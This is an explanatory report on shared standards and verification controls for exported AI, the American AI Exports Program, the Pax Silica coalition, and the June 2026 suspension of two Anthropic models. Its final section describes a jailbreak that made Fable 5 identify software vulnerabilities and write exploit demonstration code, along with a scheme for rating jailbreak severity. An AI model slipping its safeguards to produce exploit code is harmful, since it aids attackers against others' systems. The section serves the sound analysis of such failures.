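# Shared safety and security standards for exported AI products, and the technical controls that could verify them

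## What shared standards for exported AI would have to do

Shared safety and security standards for exported AI are requirements a group of governments would agree on and apply to the AI chips, models and services their companies sell abroad. Safety means preventing harm caused by an AI system, such as dangerous advice from a medical model. Security means protecting the system itself from theft, tampering and misuse. The idea comes from trade in ordinary goods, where a committee specifies what an appliance must withstand, a laboratory tests it, and an authority in another country accepts the result instead of repeating the test. Parts of such an arrangement exist for AI, but no government has yet combined them.

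*Allies and partners*, by Scott and Pan, published in June 2026 by the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, urges the United States to set up an AI export framework with its allies and partners. Scott and Pan say products sold under the framework should meet safety and security standards that the participating countries write together and then promote in international standards bodies. They also want "provable technical controls" to back the standards and create a "verifiable trust architecture". These controls are hardware or software mechanisms that produce evidence an outsider can check without relying on the supplier's word. A trust architecture is the system of keys, evidence, verifiers and institutions that lets one party rely on another's claims.

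This part of the brief is two sentences long. Elsewhere, Scott and Pan suggest that a shared security baseline include encryption, access controls, audit records and incident response, but do not specify what a control would have to prove, who would check the proof, or what a buyer could do if a check failed.

The motive for shared standards is clearer than their design. According to Scott and Pan, European and other partners fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on AI systems they depend on to force a diplomatic agreement. That fear strengthens the movement for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the data and computing it relies on. Scott and Pan therefore recommend combining American and allied components rather than selling allies a wholly American "stack" (the layers from chips up to applications). The goal of the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied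 World on the American AI Stack* (2026) is instead for the United States to become the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. A country with that goal could write its own standard and invite customers to accept it. The US government's current American AI Exports Program draws on both approaches. It promotes the American stack but offers partner countries' leading AI companies a place in it.

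No standard can remove a government's power to order its companies to stop serving a country (a "kill switch"). Scott and Pan treat continuity of service as a separate matter, to be handled through contingency plans and diplomatic assurances, and it is worth keeping distinct from whether a product is safe and free of tampering.

### What the buyer receives

How much a foreign buyer can check depends on what changes hands.

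| Form of export | What the buyer holds | What the buyer can examine | What the supplier can change after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Physical hardware | The device and its performance, but hardly its internal circuits | The chip's built-in software, if the buyer installs updates |
| Downloadable model | A file of model weights | Every byte of the file, and the model's behaviour under any test | Nothing in the copy the buyer already has |
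| Hosted model | An account on the supplier's service | The answers to the buyer's own questions | The model, its safeguards and the buyer's access |
| Application | A program, often with a hosted model behind it | The part that runs on the buyer's machines | Whatever runs on the supplier's servers |

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. No one can tell how a model will behave just by reading the billions of numbers in the file, but a buyer who has the file can run it as often as it likes, give it to a laboratory of its choice, and keep it on a machine with no internet connection. As long as the file is unchanged, the laboratory's findings still apply to it months later.

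A hosted model stays on the supplier's servers, and the buyer sends it questions over the internet. The buyer can test the answers but cannot reliably tell from them whether the supplier has swapped in a smaller model, changed the hidden instructions or kept a log of the questions. Applications often combine local software with a hosted model. For example, a hospital may install a program on its own computers that sends every hard question to a server abroad.

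Suppliers have their own reasons to prefer hosting a model over releasing its weights. Once the weights are out, a supplier cannot recall them from someone who strips out the safeguards or fix a flaw in copies it no longer controls. Buyers can inspect a model most fully when they have its weights, but that is also when the seller has the least control, so a standard that rewarded only openness to inspection would undermine some of its own security aims. The problem is sharper for American exporters. Scott and Pan observe that China courts emerging economies with open-source technology, while the United States offers proprietary AI. When the American product is a hosted model, the standard and its controls have to make up for the inspection that the buyer cannot carry out.

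### From a standard to a certificate

A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The document doesn't show whether a particular product meets the standard, so a buyer also needs conformity assessment, which can be testing, inspection, audit or certification. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the usual sequence.

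A hypothetical standard might require a hosting company to encrypt its customers' data and record each time an administrator opens it. An auditor examines the company's servers and records and writes a report. A certifier reviews the report, decides whether the company meets the standard and, if so, issues a certificate. The certifier then rechecks the company at intervals, which is called surveillance. If the company no longer meets the standard, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

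It matters who carries out the assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out the formal vocabulary. It calls an assessment "first-party" if the supplier does it, "second-party" if a purchaser or user does it, and "third-party" only if the body doing it is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. An assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party if the supplier controls the work. ISO and IEC reserve "certification" for a third party's statement and call a supplier's own statement a "declaration". By these definitions, the safety results that an AI developer publishes about its own model are a declaration at most, even if a contractor ran the tests under the developer's direction.

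Somebody also has to check the certifiers. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent to assess conformity. ISO is not directly involved in certification or accreditation. A company that wants a certificate must find an outside certification body, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* page explains. National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers and laboratories, and then evaluate one another. Until 1 January 2026, two global organisations coordinated that work, one for laboratories and inspectors and the other mainly for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) then replaced both, and a single recognition arrangement replaced the previous two.

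Under mutual recognition, governments or certifiers agree to accept one another's test results or certificates, so an exporter doesn't have to repeat the whole testing and certification process in every market. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Cernat, which found that such agreements tend to raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent, though this figure is not specific to AI.

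Carnahan and Phelps warn that if a buyer wants an electrically safe coffee pot, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not help, however carefully the laboratory does its tests. An AI certificate could easily have the same defect. A hosting company might pass every test of locks, encryption and staff vetting while the model on its servers gives dangerous advice. Carnahan and Phelps also say that standards should contain requirements that can be objectively verified, but much of what people want from safe AI is hard to verify that way. The WTO secretariat reports that scholars dispute whether countries can agree at all on standards that involve ethical and social values. Definitions and terminology are easier to agree on, and some international AI standards of that kind already exist.

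The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about past events or results already obtained, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. An assessor can verify that a file is the one the laboratory tested, but can at most find it plausible that the model will be safe in a buyer's hospitals.

### What trade law adds

Trade law, which Scott and Pan do not discuss, gives a strong reason for their insistence on international standards bodies. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations. Under Article 2.4, a member that needs a technical regulation must use relevant international standards as a basis for it, where they exist or are close to completion, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, which can include national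 security. Article 2.5 adds an incentive by requiring other members to presume that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows the international standard and pursues an objective the agreement names, unless someone shows otherwise.

An allied standard that became an international one would therefore carry weight in countries that never joined the alliance. But the agreement counts a body as international only if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, so a standard that a closed group of allies wrote and adopted on their own would probably not qualify. To gain the legal advantage, the allies would have to take their draft to an organisation such as ISO, where China also has a vote, and accept the result.

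The agreement pushes governments fairly hard to adopt common requirements, but much less hard to accept one another's test results and certificates. Members must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", and only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to their own. Accreditation counts as evidence of a laboratory's competence. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition when another member asks, but does not require them to reach a deal.

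Article 1.4 of the agreement excludes the purchasing specifications that government bodies write for their own needs, so the rule does not apply when a ministry chooses an AI system for its own use. The agreement also excludes services, and the WTO secretariat describes developing and implementing AI as, at its core, a computer service. Services come under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has only limited provisions on standards. Its market access guarantees apply only where a member has made a commitment, and 84 of 141 national schedules contain one on computer services.

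The boundary is less clear in practice than in the texts. From March 2022 to June 2023, the WTO committee on technical barriers discussed a concern about the European Union's AI Act, which covers both standalone AI systems and those built into physical products. One question was whether regulators could demand a system's source code during certification. Even so, the duty to use international standards is firmest for chips and devices, and it may not apply at all to a hosted model sold to a ministry abroad, which the buyer is least able to inspect.

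Updates raise a further problem. Under Article 5.2.7, when a supplier changes a product after assessment, the importing country may require only as much reassessment as it needs to be confident that the product still conforms. This rule is sensible for a small change to a simple product, such as a new handle on a kettle, but it is less clear how much retesting it would allow for a model that its supplier retrains every few weeks.

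### When the seller's own government signs the certificate

Certification by the exporting government would be the quickest option for an exported model, but it may achieve little. Nguyen explains why in *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, using China as the example. Chinese rules require approval of generative AI models before public release, and Nguyen thinks this speeds up deployment at home, where the same government controls supply and demand. The approval loses its value abroad, because a procurement officer in Europe has to justify the purchase to people who do not recognise the certificate. Nguyen expects the market to divide as a result, with Chinese systems selling where price matters most and independently validated ones commanding higher prices in hospitals, banks and public administration.

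The same reasoning applies to the American government, which finances and promotes AI exports and so has an interest in the sale. On paper it might still count as a third party, since it is neither the supplier nor the user, but ISO and IEC treat impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate concept. A buyer who worries about the kill switch has a more basic objection. The buyer doubts how the certifying government itself will act, and that government's assurance about a supplier's product does not address this.

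Nguyen proposes independent validation instead, modeled on aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated crashes and published its findings, and a separate scheme let people in the industry report near misses under legal protection. Foreign airlines then adopted American safety standards because their insurers and partners asked for them. For AI, Nguyen wants NIST to set common metrics and test procedures, accounting firms to audit AI systems as they audit accounts, and Congress to spend $50 million to $100 million a year on independent evaluation. Nguyen adds that current evaluators are in a weak position because most of their money comes from a small group of philanthropists and from the laboratories they evaluate.

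Nguyen's essay argues by analogy and offers no procurement data to show that buyers reject Chinese certificates on these grounds or pay more for independent ones. The aviation example also shows something slightly different from what it seems to, because the National Transportation Safety Board is itself an American federal agency. Foreigners came to rely on it even though it belonged to the seller's government, and it investigated independently and published its findings. An official certificate can therefore have value abroad, but the government behind it has to show that its inspectors can publish findings that embarrass its own exporters. Nguyen also wants American standards to become the global benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with Scott and Pan's wish for allies to write standards jointly.

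### Checking a downloaded model

Technical controls can reduce how much a buyer has to rely on certificates. For example, a health ministry might download the weights of a model that a respected laboratory has tested, and want to know whether its copy matches the one the laboratory tested.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The laboratory prints the hash of the tested file in its published report, and the ministry compares it with the hash of its own copy. If the hashes differ, the files differ, whether because of a faulty download, a newer version or tampering. If they match, the ministry can treat the files as identical, because an unrelated file has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching and nobody has published a practical way to construct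 a match on purpose.

That comparison assumes the published hash is genuine. An attacker who controlled the website could replace both the model and the report, and the false pair would match. The laboratory can guard against this with a digital signature. It keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. It combines the private key with the hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that hash. An attacker without the private key cannot make a valid signature for an altered file.

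The ministry still has to know that the public key belongs to the laboratory. Another organisation can vouch for the key by signing it, but then the ministry has to verify that organisation's key too. The chain ends at a root of trust, the key or component that the ministry must trust because it checks everything else against it. NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Choosing the root is partly a political decision. It could be a key that the laboratory's staff handed over in person. If it is a key that an American manufacturer built into a chip, every later check depends on that manufacturer and on whatever its government can compel it to do.

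A matching hash and a valid signature show that the laboratory's findings apply to the ministry's file, but the model may still be unsafe, because those findings may be poor. With a hosted model, the ministry cannot make this check, because it has no file from which to compute a hash and compare it with the one the supplier sends. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the code it is running, is an attempt to fill that gap.

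### Four questions for any arrangement

A treaty on certificates and a chip that reports its location work very differently, but a foreign buyer can ask the same four questions about both: who wrote the rule, who checks compliance, what evidence crosses the border, and what must still be taken on trust.

Who writes a standard affects what it covers. Companies that draft a standard for their own models may cover theft of the weights thoroughly but leave out notice periods for ending a service, which a European ministry might care about more. The buyer also needs to know whether the organization that checks compliance depends on the seller for money, access or permission to publish. A laboratory that can test only the version a supplier chooses to show it is less independent than its accreditation suggests.

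Buyers often receive little evidence about a product. Article 5.2.4 of the WTO agreement protects the confidentiality of what assessors learn, for good commercial reasons, so a foreign buyer may see a one-page certificate but never the test report behind it. A signed hash supports a much narrower claim than a certificate, but the buyer can check it independently.

Some trust is always necessary. Even after doing everything right, the health ministry relies on the root key, the laboratory's competence, and the assumption that the laboratory's test questions resemble the ones its doctors will ask.

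## The American AI Exports Program and the Pax Silica coalition

The American AI Exports Program is a US government scheme that selects packages of mostly American AI products and helps companies sell them abroad. Pax Silica is a coalition of governments, led by the US State Department, that aims to secure the supply chains AI depends on. Kucik (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Ecosystems*, describes the program as the commercial engine of American strategy and the coalition as its diplomatic foundation. They give allied governments a sales channel and a place to meet, but neither has yet produced a shared safety or security standard.

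### From an executive order to a menu of packages

President Trump created the programme on 23 July 2025 by signing Executive Order 14320. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to choose "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government would then support their export with loans, guarantees and technical assistance. The White House also promised from the start, in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, that the exports would "promote U.S. standards and governance models".

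The Department of Commerce was due to invite proposals by 21 October 2025. It opened a public consultation that day instead, and accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said the number exceeded expectations, but former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin.

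On 16 November 2026 the department designated the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". A consortium is a team of companies led by one American company, the "anchor member". Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia.

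American commercial diplomats will now offer the packages to foreign buyers from what the department calls a "menu". A designated package gets priority when its companies want diplomatic help, an export licence review or a referral for federal finance, but it is not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. A second route, for "on-demand" consortia, opened on 30 November. Companies can use it to seek support for a single deal and need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

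One of the 33 packages comes from Salesforce, an American business software company. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes the package as a cloud service on American infrastructure that runs AI agents on models from Salesforce and other companies. A ministry that bought it would probably have only an account, so it could inspect little for itself.

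### Who may supply what

The US Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for the first round. A package must cover five layers, and the firmest conditions concern the suppliers' nationality.

| Layer | What it covers | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | Presumption in the package's favour if at least 51 per cent of the value is US content |
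| 2. Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | No provider from a "country of concern" |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner must be at least 51 per cent American, with exceptions |
| 4. Security | Security and cybersecurity measures for models and systems | No provider from a country of concern |
| 5. Applications | Programs for a sector or task, such as health care or law | No provider from a country of concern |

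An American defence law defines the countries of concern, and GPPi takes the term to mean China. The ban also prevents any package from including an open-weight (downloadable) model developed by a company from a country of concern.

The 51 per cent figure for hardware is a presumption rather than a strict quota. If a hardware offer is worth $100 million and $51 million of that is US content, which includes assembly as well as parts, the department presumes that it meets the content part of its "national interest" test. The department can still reject a package that reaches 51 per cent or approve one that falls short.

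In exceptional cases, the department can let a foreign company supply the models or the largest share of the hardware. It calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. For example, GPPi says Mistral, a French AI developer, could provide the model in a package for France while American partners provided the hardware. The exception applies only in the company's home country, so Mistral could not use it to sell to Poland. Foreign firms can join the data, security and application layers more freely, but they cannot lead a consortium.

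The name is easy to confuse with "AI National Champions", the name of a list of American companies that the administration reportedly plans to publish. The Wall Street Journal expects the list to have more than 25 companies, possibly including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

### What "vetted" means

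On the programme's *AI Consortia* page, the US Department of Commerce describes the packages on the menu as "vetted". The published rules require no test, although a foreign buyer might assume from that word that the packages have been tested.

One part of the call is headed "Control and Standards Test" and covers the data, security and application layers. The control test is the ban on suppliers from countries of concern. For the standards test, the anchor member only has to describe the package's privacy and security measures and name the American cybersecurity standards they "would comply with", or comparable frameworks that suit the target market. The words "would comply" allow an applicant to describe its plans.

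The department considers whether a proposed package "advances outcomes consistent with American standards". Its examples are two NIST documents, the Cybersecurity Framework, which is a voluntary guide to managing an organisation's security risks, and Special Publication 800-53B, which sets baseline security controls for federal information systems. It also accepts comparable frameworks. No particular standard is therefore compulsory, and an applicant needs no certificate, outside test or technical proof. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the applicant's description is at most a supplier's declaration.

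The two NIST documents would be a sensible starting point for protecting a data centre, but neither contains a test of whether a medical model gives dangerous advice. The department also does not ask applicants for evidence of how their models behave, so its requirements cover security on paper but not safety.

The Secretary of Commerce makes the decision after consulting the Secretaries of State, War and Energy and the director of the White House science office. There is no scoring formula, and no single factor has to be decisive. The department's International Trade Administration, whose job is to promote American exports, runs the programme, reviews the proposals and helps sell the chosen packages. Nguyen's objection to Chinese government certificates therefore applies fairly strongly here.

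A buyer also can't tell much from a designation about what it will receive. A consortium must be able to offer all five layers, but an individual sale can leave some out, including the security layer. The department describes no follow-up inspections like those a certifier would carry out, and no procedure for withdrawing a designation. It also intends to keep properly marked commercial information in the proposals confidential. This is normal in procurement, but a foreign ministry may therefore never see the security description on which the department relied.

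Stricter checks may come later, because each sale must still comply with export controls, and licences for advanced chips can carry security conditions. Those conditions mainly protect the United States against diversion of its technology, so the buyer would have to obtain separate assurance that the product is safe.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Shared standards would more plausibly come from Pax Silica, the diplomatic coalition named after the Latin for peace and the compound refined into silicon for chips. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it with a declaration on 12 December 2025. AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* describes the declaration as non-binding. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 member countries, plus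 the European Union and Taiwan, after a second summit in June 2026. Bean reports criticism that the coalition is unfocused, is too centred on the United States, and oddly leaves out Canada and Mexico, but defends it.

On 15 November 2026, the day before Commerce designated its consortia, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. No later signatories appear in news reports up to early December. The European Union and Germany had joined Pax Silica in June, but neither the EU nor any of its member states signed. The declaration therefore does not yet link the American programme to the EU, the market with the most detailed AI law.

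The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full, centers on two definitions. "Sensitive technologies" include the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. The definition covers technologies that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they stole or acquired them, as well as technologies whose misuse could endanger the participants' economic or national security. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications, energy and digital platforms whose disruption, hostile control or exposure of data would cause significant harm. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor".

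These definitions could help allies coordinate against smuggling or sabotage. They are less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether an imported model is reliable, because a model that gives bad advice without hostile interference hardly fits either definition. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence" for some participants.

In the declaration, the ten governments also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department's announcement lists five proposed subjects:

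- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains across the AI stack
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The last group would be the natural place to write a common security baseline for exported models, but at the signing the groups were still only proposals. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, reported in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) that participants discussed what they could deliver over the next six months. At the same event, the Emirati delegate discussed "end-to-end security" for models with the president of CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security products and would gain from strict requirements.

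The "common baseline" that the State Department says the partnership has consists of the two definitions. The declaration contains no product requirements, assessment method or promise by members to accept one another's test results. It creates a forum whose members could choose to write standards. Such a standard would carry weight under WTO rules only if it went through an open international body.

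### Sovereignty with American technology

The administration tells foreign governments that they can control AI without building all of it themselves. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific governments in August 2025, White House science director Michael Kratsios told delegates that Washington wanted them to have the "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization" they demanded, and would help American companies provide it. By February 2026 the administration was calling this offer "sovereign AI" (Chavez 2026, *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*). On this view, a country becomes sovereign by running American systems on its own terms, and a global authority over AI would only hinder this. A White House adviser has said that the United States "totally" rejects global AI governance, according to a headline in New India Abroad.

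International standards can exist without a global regulator, and they often come from companies' own engineers. The government pursues some of that work separately, including through NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. But the officials who promote the exports have a national aim. William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary in charge of the programme, hopes that the world's AI infrastructure will rest on "American technology, standards, and values", in the words of a US Department of Commerce release. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, wants American-led systems to be "the global default". Helberg warned in the same speech, published by the Hudson Institute, that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash", and many of America's partners have a similar fear about Washington.

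China objects to the coalition's exclusivity. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrases Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying, when asked about the San Francisco Declaration, that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". At the launch of Pax Silica, the State Department had said that it wanted to reduce coercive dependencies and did not mean to isolate any country. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the export programme, whose rules bar Chinese companies and models. China has its own interest in objecting, since it leads a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its objection still matters for standards because it votes in bodies such as ISO.

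American and European critics mainly criticise the programme's lack of direction. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil argue that the government has left the main strategic choices to whichever companies apply. It gives applicants little guidance on which markets to target, how they will be judged or what partner countries want. Winter-Levy and Tawil fear that the programme will support deals that companies would have made anyway.

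They also concede that a better design would face dilemmas. The deals that most need government help are the most likely to become expensive projects with little use, and governments in the markets where China competes hardest are the least willing to choose a side. Even so, vague criteria are a particular problem for standards, because applicants would have a reason to pay for independent testing if they knew it would count in their favour.

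GPPi makes a similar complaint about the undefined "national interest" and adds that so much discretion leaves room for cronyism. It offers two readings of the programme. The first is that the administration has no coherent plan and its departments disagree about how to deal with foreign partners. The second is that the programme is a deliberate tool of trade policy, and that Washington could make access to restricted technology conditional on buying the rest of the American stack. GPPi expects both to be partly true.

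Events in 2026 gave some support to the first reading. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration "set fire to its own strategy" when it told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Four days after the San Francisco signing, new chip rules began requiring additional licences for exports to two of the signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Either reading will worry a buyer who doubts the supplier's government, because incoherent policy can interrupt a service as effectively as a deliberate threat.

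### Proposals to add proof

Several organisations have proposed ways to add stronger assurance to the packages. Some proposals would require foreign buyers to show the US government that they are not passing chips to China, while others would let buyers check the American product.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed both kinds in its December 2025 response to Commerce's consultation. To protect American interests, it wanted baseline rules for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power. The rules could include customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. Winter-Levy and Tawil later recommended much the same conditions.

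For buyers, IFP proposed a "sovereign evaluations toolkit", hardware and software that would let a partner country test an American model on its own premises. The tests would cover general dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and compliance with local law. The toolkit would use confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while processing it, so the supplier would not have to hand over readable weights. IFP argues that the hardware could also help to show that the model under test is the one the supplier will deploy. It wanted the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to lead the design.

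This proposal comes closest to what Scott and Pan seem to want, but Commerce did not make it a condition in the April call. The proposal would also put an American agency in charge of designing the toolkit that foreigners use to check American models. A buyer would want to add its own tests and have outside experts examine the toolkit.

However, IFP also prefers cloud services run by American companies to hardware sales, partly because the operator can "revoke access if necessary". This ability is a reasonable protection against misuse, but it also gives the operator the "kill switch" that partners fear. Confidential computing can stop an operator from reading a hospital's data, but not from closing the hospital's account.

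CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, suggests the simpler remedy of adding American open-weight models to the programme's menu, since a buyer can adapt and audit them without depending on American servers. The existing rules already relax the American ownership requirement for an open-weight model if an eligible American company deploys, secures and supports it. However, the supplier gives up control of the model's safeguards, and CNAS accepts that the need for safeguards grows as models become more capable.

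Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy with a commercial stake in the idea, proposes a more elaborate scheme in *Verifying the Stack* (2026). Under its "verification-by-design", an AI installation would continuously produce evidence that it is complying with its rules. The firm also wants large deployments to include an outside security consultant as standard, with the degree of oversight depending on the risk. It discloses that it already holds such a role, with Commerce's approval, for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, and that its team, while at another firm, helped design the controlled environment used by G42, an Emirati AI company.

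Those two installations are also the consultancy's main evidence that the approach works. It notes that the Saudi machine is the fastest in the Middle East and ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. This suggests that strict controls need not slow a computer down much, but it doesn't show that they would catch a violation. The consultancy calls the two cases "flagship proofs, not yet a population", because both had backing from heads of state and individually negotiated licence terms. The rules that the Saudi system verifies come from American export licences, so the evidence it produces mainly helps Washington check on the buyer.

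Foreign governments could ask for safety evidence before Washington changes the rules. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest that, for some important deals, US agencies should turn a partner's demands into a procurement memo, collect competing American bids and let the partner choose. The new on-demand route could allow this. A health ministry could ask in its memo for an independent laboratory's full report and a signed hash of the tested model, and companies seeking the contract would have to decide whether to provide them.

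## The June 2026 suspension of two American models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to stop giving foreigners access to the company's two newest models. The department was still accepting proposals for its AI export packages at the time. Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

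### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that wanted to find and fix flaws in their own software.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model anywhere, including the United States. The rule applied even to its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its older models stayed online.

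An online service can hardly tell which of its users are foreigners. As R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, people register with an email address, nobody asks their nationality, and they can easily disguise their location. Knowing their location would not have been enough, because the order also covered a foreign engineer in a San Francisco office.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international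 partners, so American organisations got the more powerful model back first.

### The evidence behind the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies some of its computing power. They had found a "jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

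Anthropic then tested other models and reports that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. The company says the jailbreak reached only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters block to keep a wide margin around anything dangerous. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get elsewhere, even from China. But Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, with a great deal of revenue at stake.

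The government described the finding very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

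Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said the order had not needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

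Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Almost six weeks after the order, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

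Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that assessment applies to the old safeguards too, the case for a worldwide shutdown looks weak. However, the assessment comes from Anthropic's announcement, which doesn't include CAISI's methods or results.

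The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. The Fable 5 that returned in July was therefore a slightly different product from the one customers had tried in June, and a buyer with a test report on the June version would have had to check how much of it still applied.

### Rating a safeguard failure

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed four criteria for doing so, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first two cover what an attacker gains, and the others cover how soon a jailbreak could cause real harm.

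The table applies them to an invented case. A bank's security team finds that a hosted model's safeguards don't stop it from explaining a flaw in one old brand of printer software. The last column shows how the ratings would change if the team had found something worse.

| Criterion | Question | The printer finding | A worse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the failure take an attacker beyond tools that are already available? | Low: two free models explain the same flaw | High: no other public model can do this |
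| Breadth | For how many different attack tasks does it work? | Low: one brand of printer | High: most of the software the team tried |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much human effort does an attack still need? | Low: an expert needs a week | High: it works on the first try |
| Discoverability | How easily can others get hold of the technique? | High: someone has posted it online | High: someone has posted it online |

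A supplier could reasonably respond to the printer finding by correcting its filter within days and telling customers what had happened, while keeping the service running. The worse finding would justify immediately switching off help with security tasks for everyone except vetted users, but a hospital could keep using the model to summarise patients' notes. The ratings would not support a worldwide shutdown in either case.

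These responses, like the findings, are invented. Anthropic's June proposal specified a response only for the most severe class of jailbreak. The company would start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The proposal also left open how to combine the four scores.

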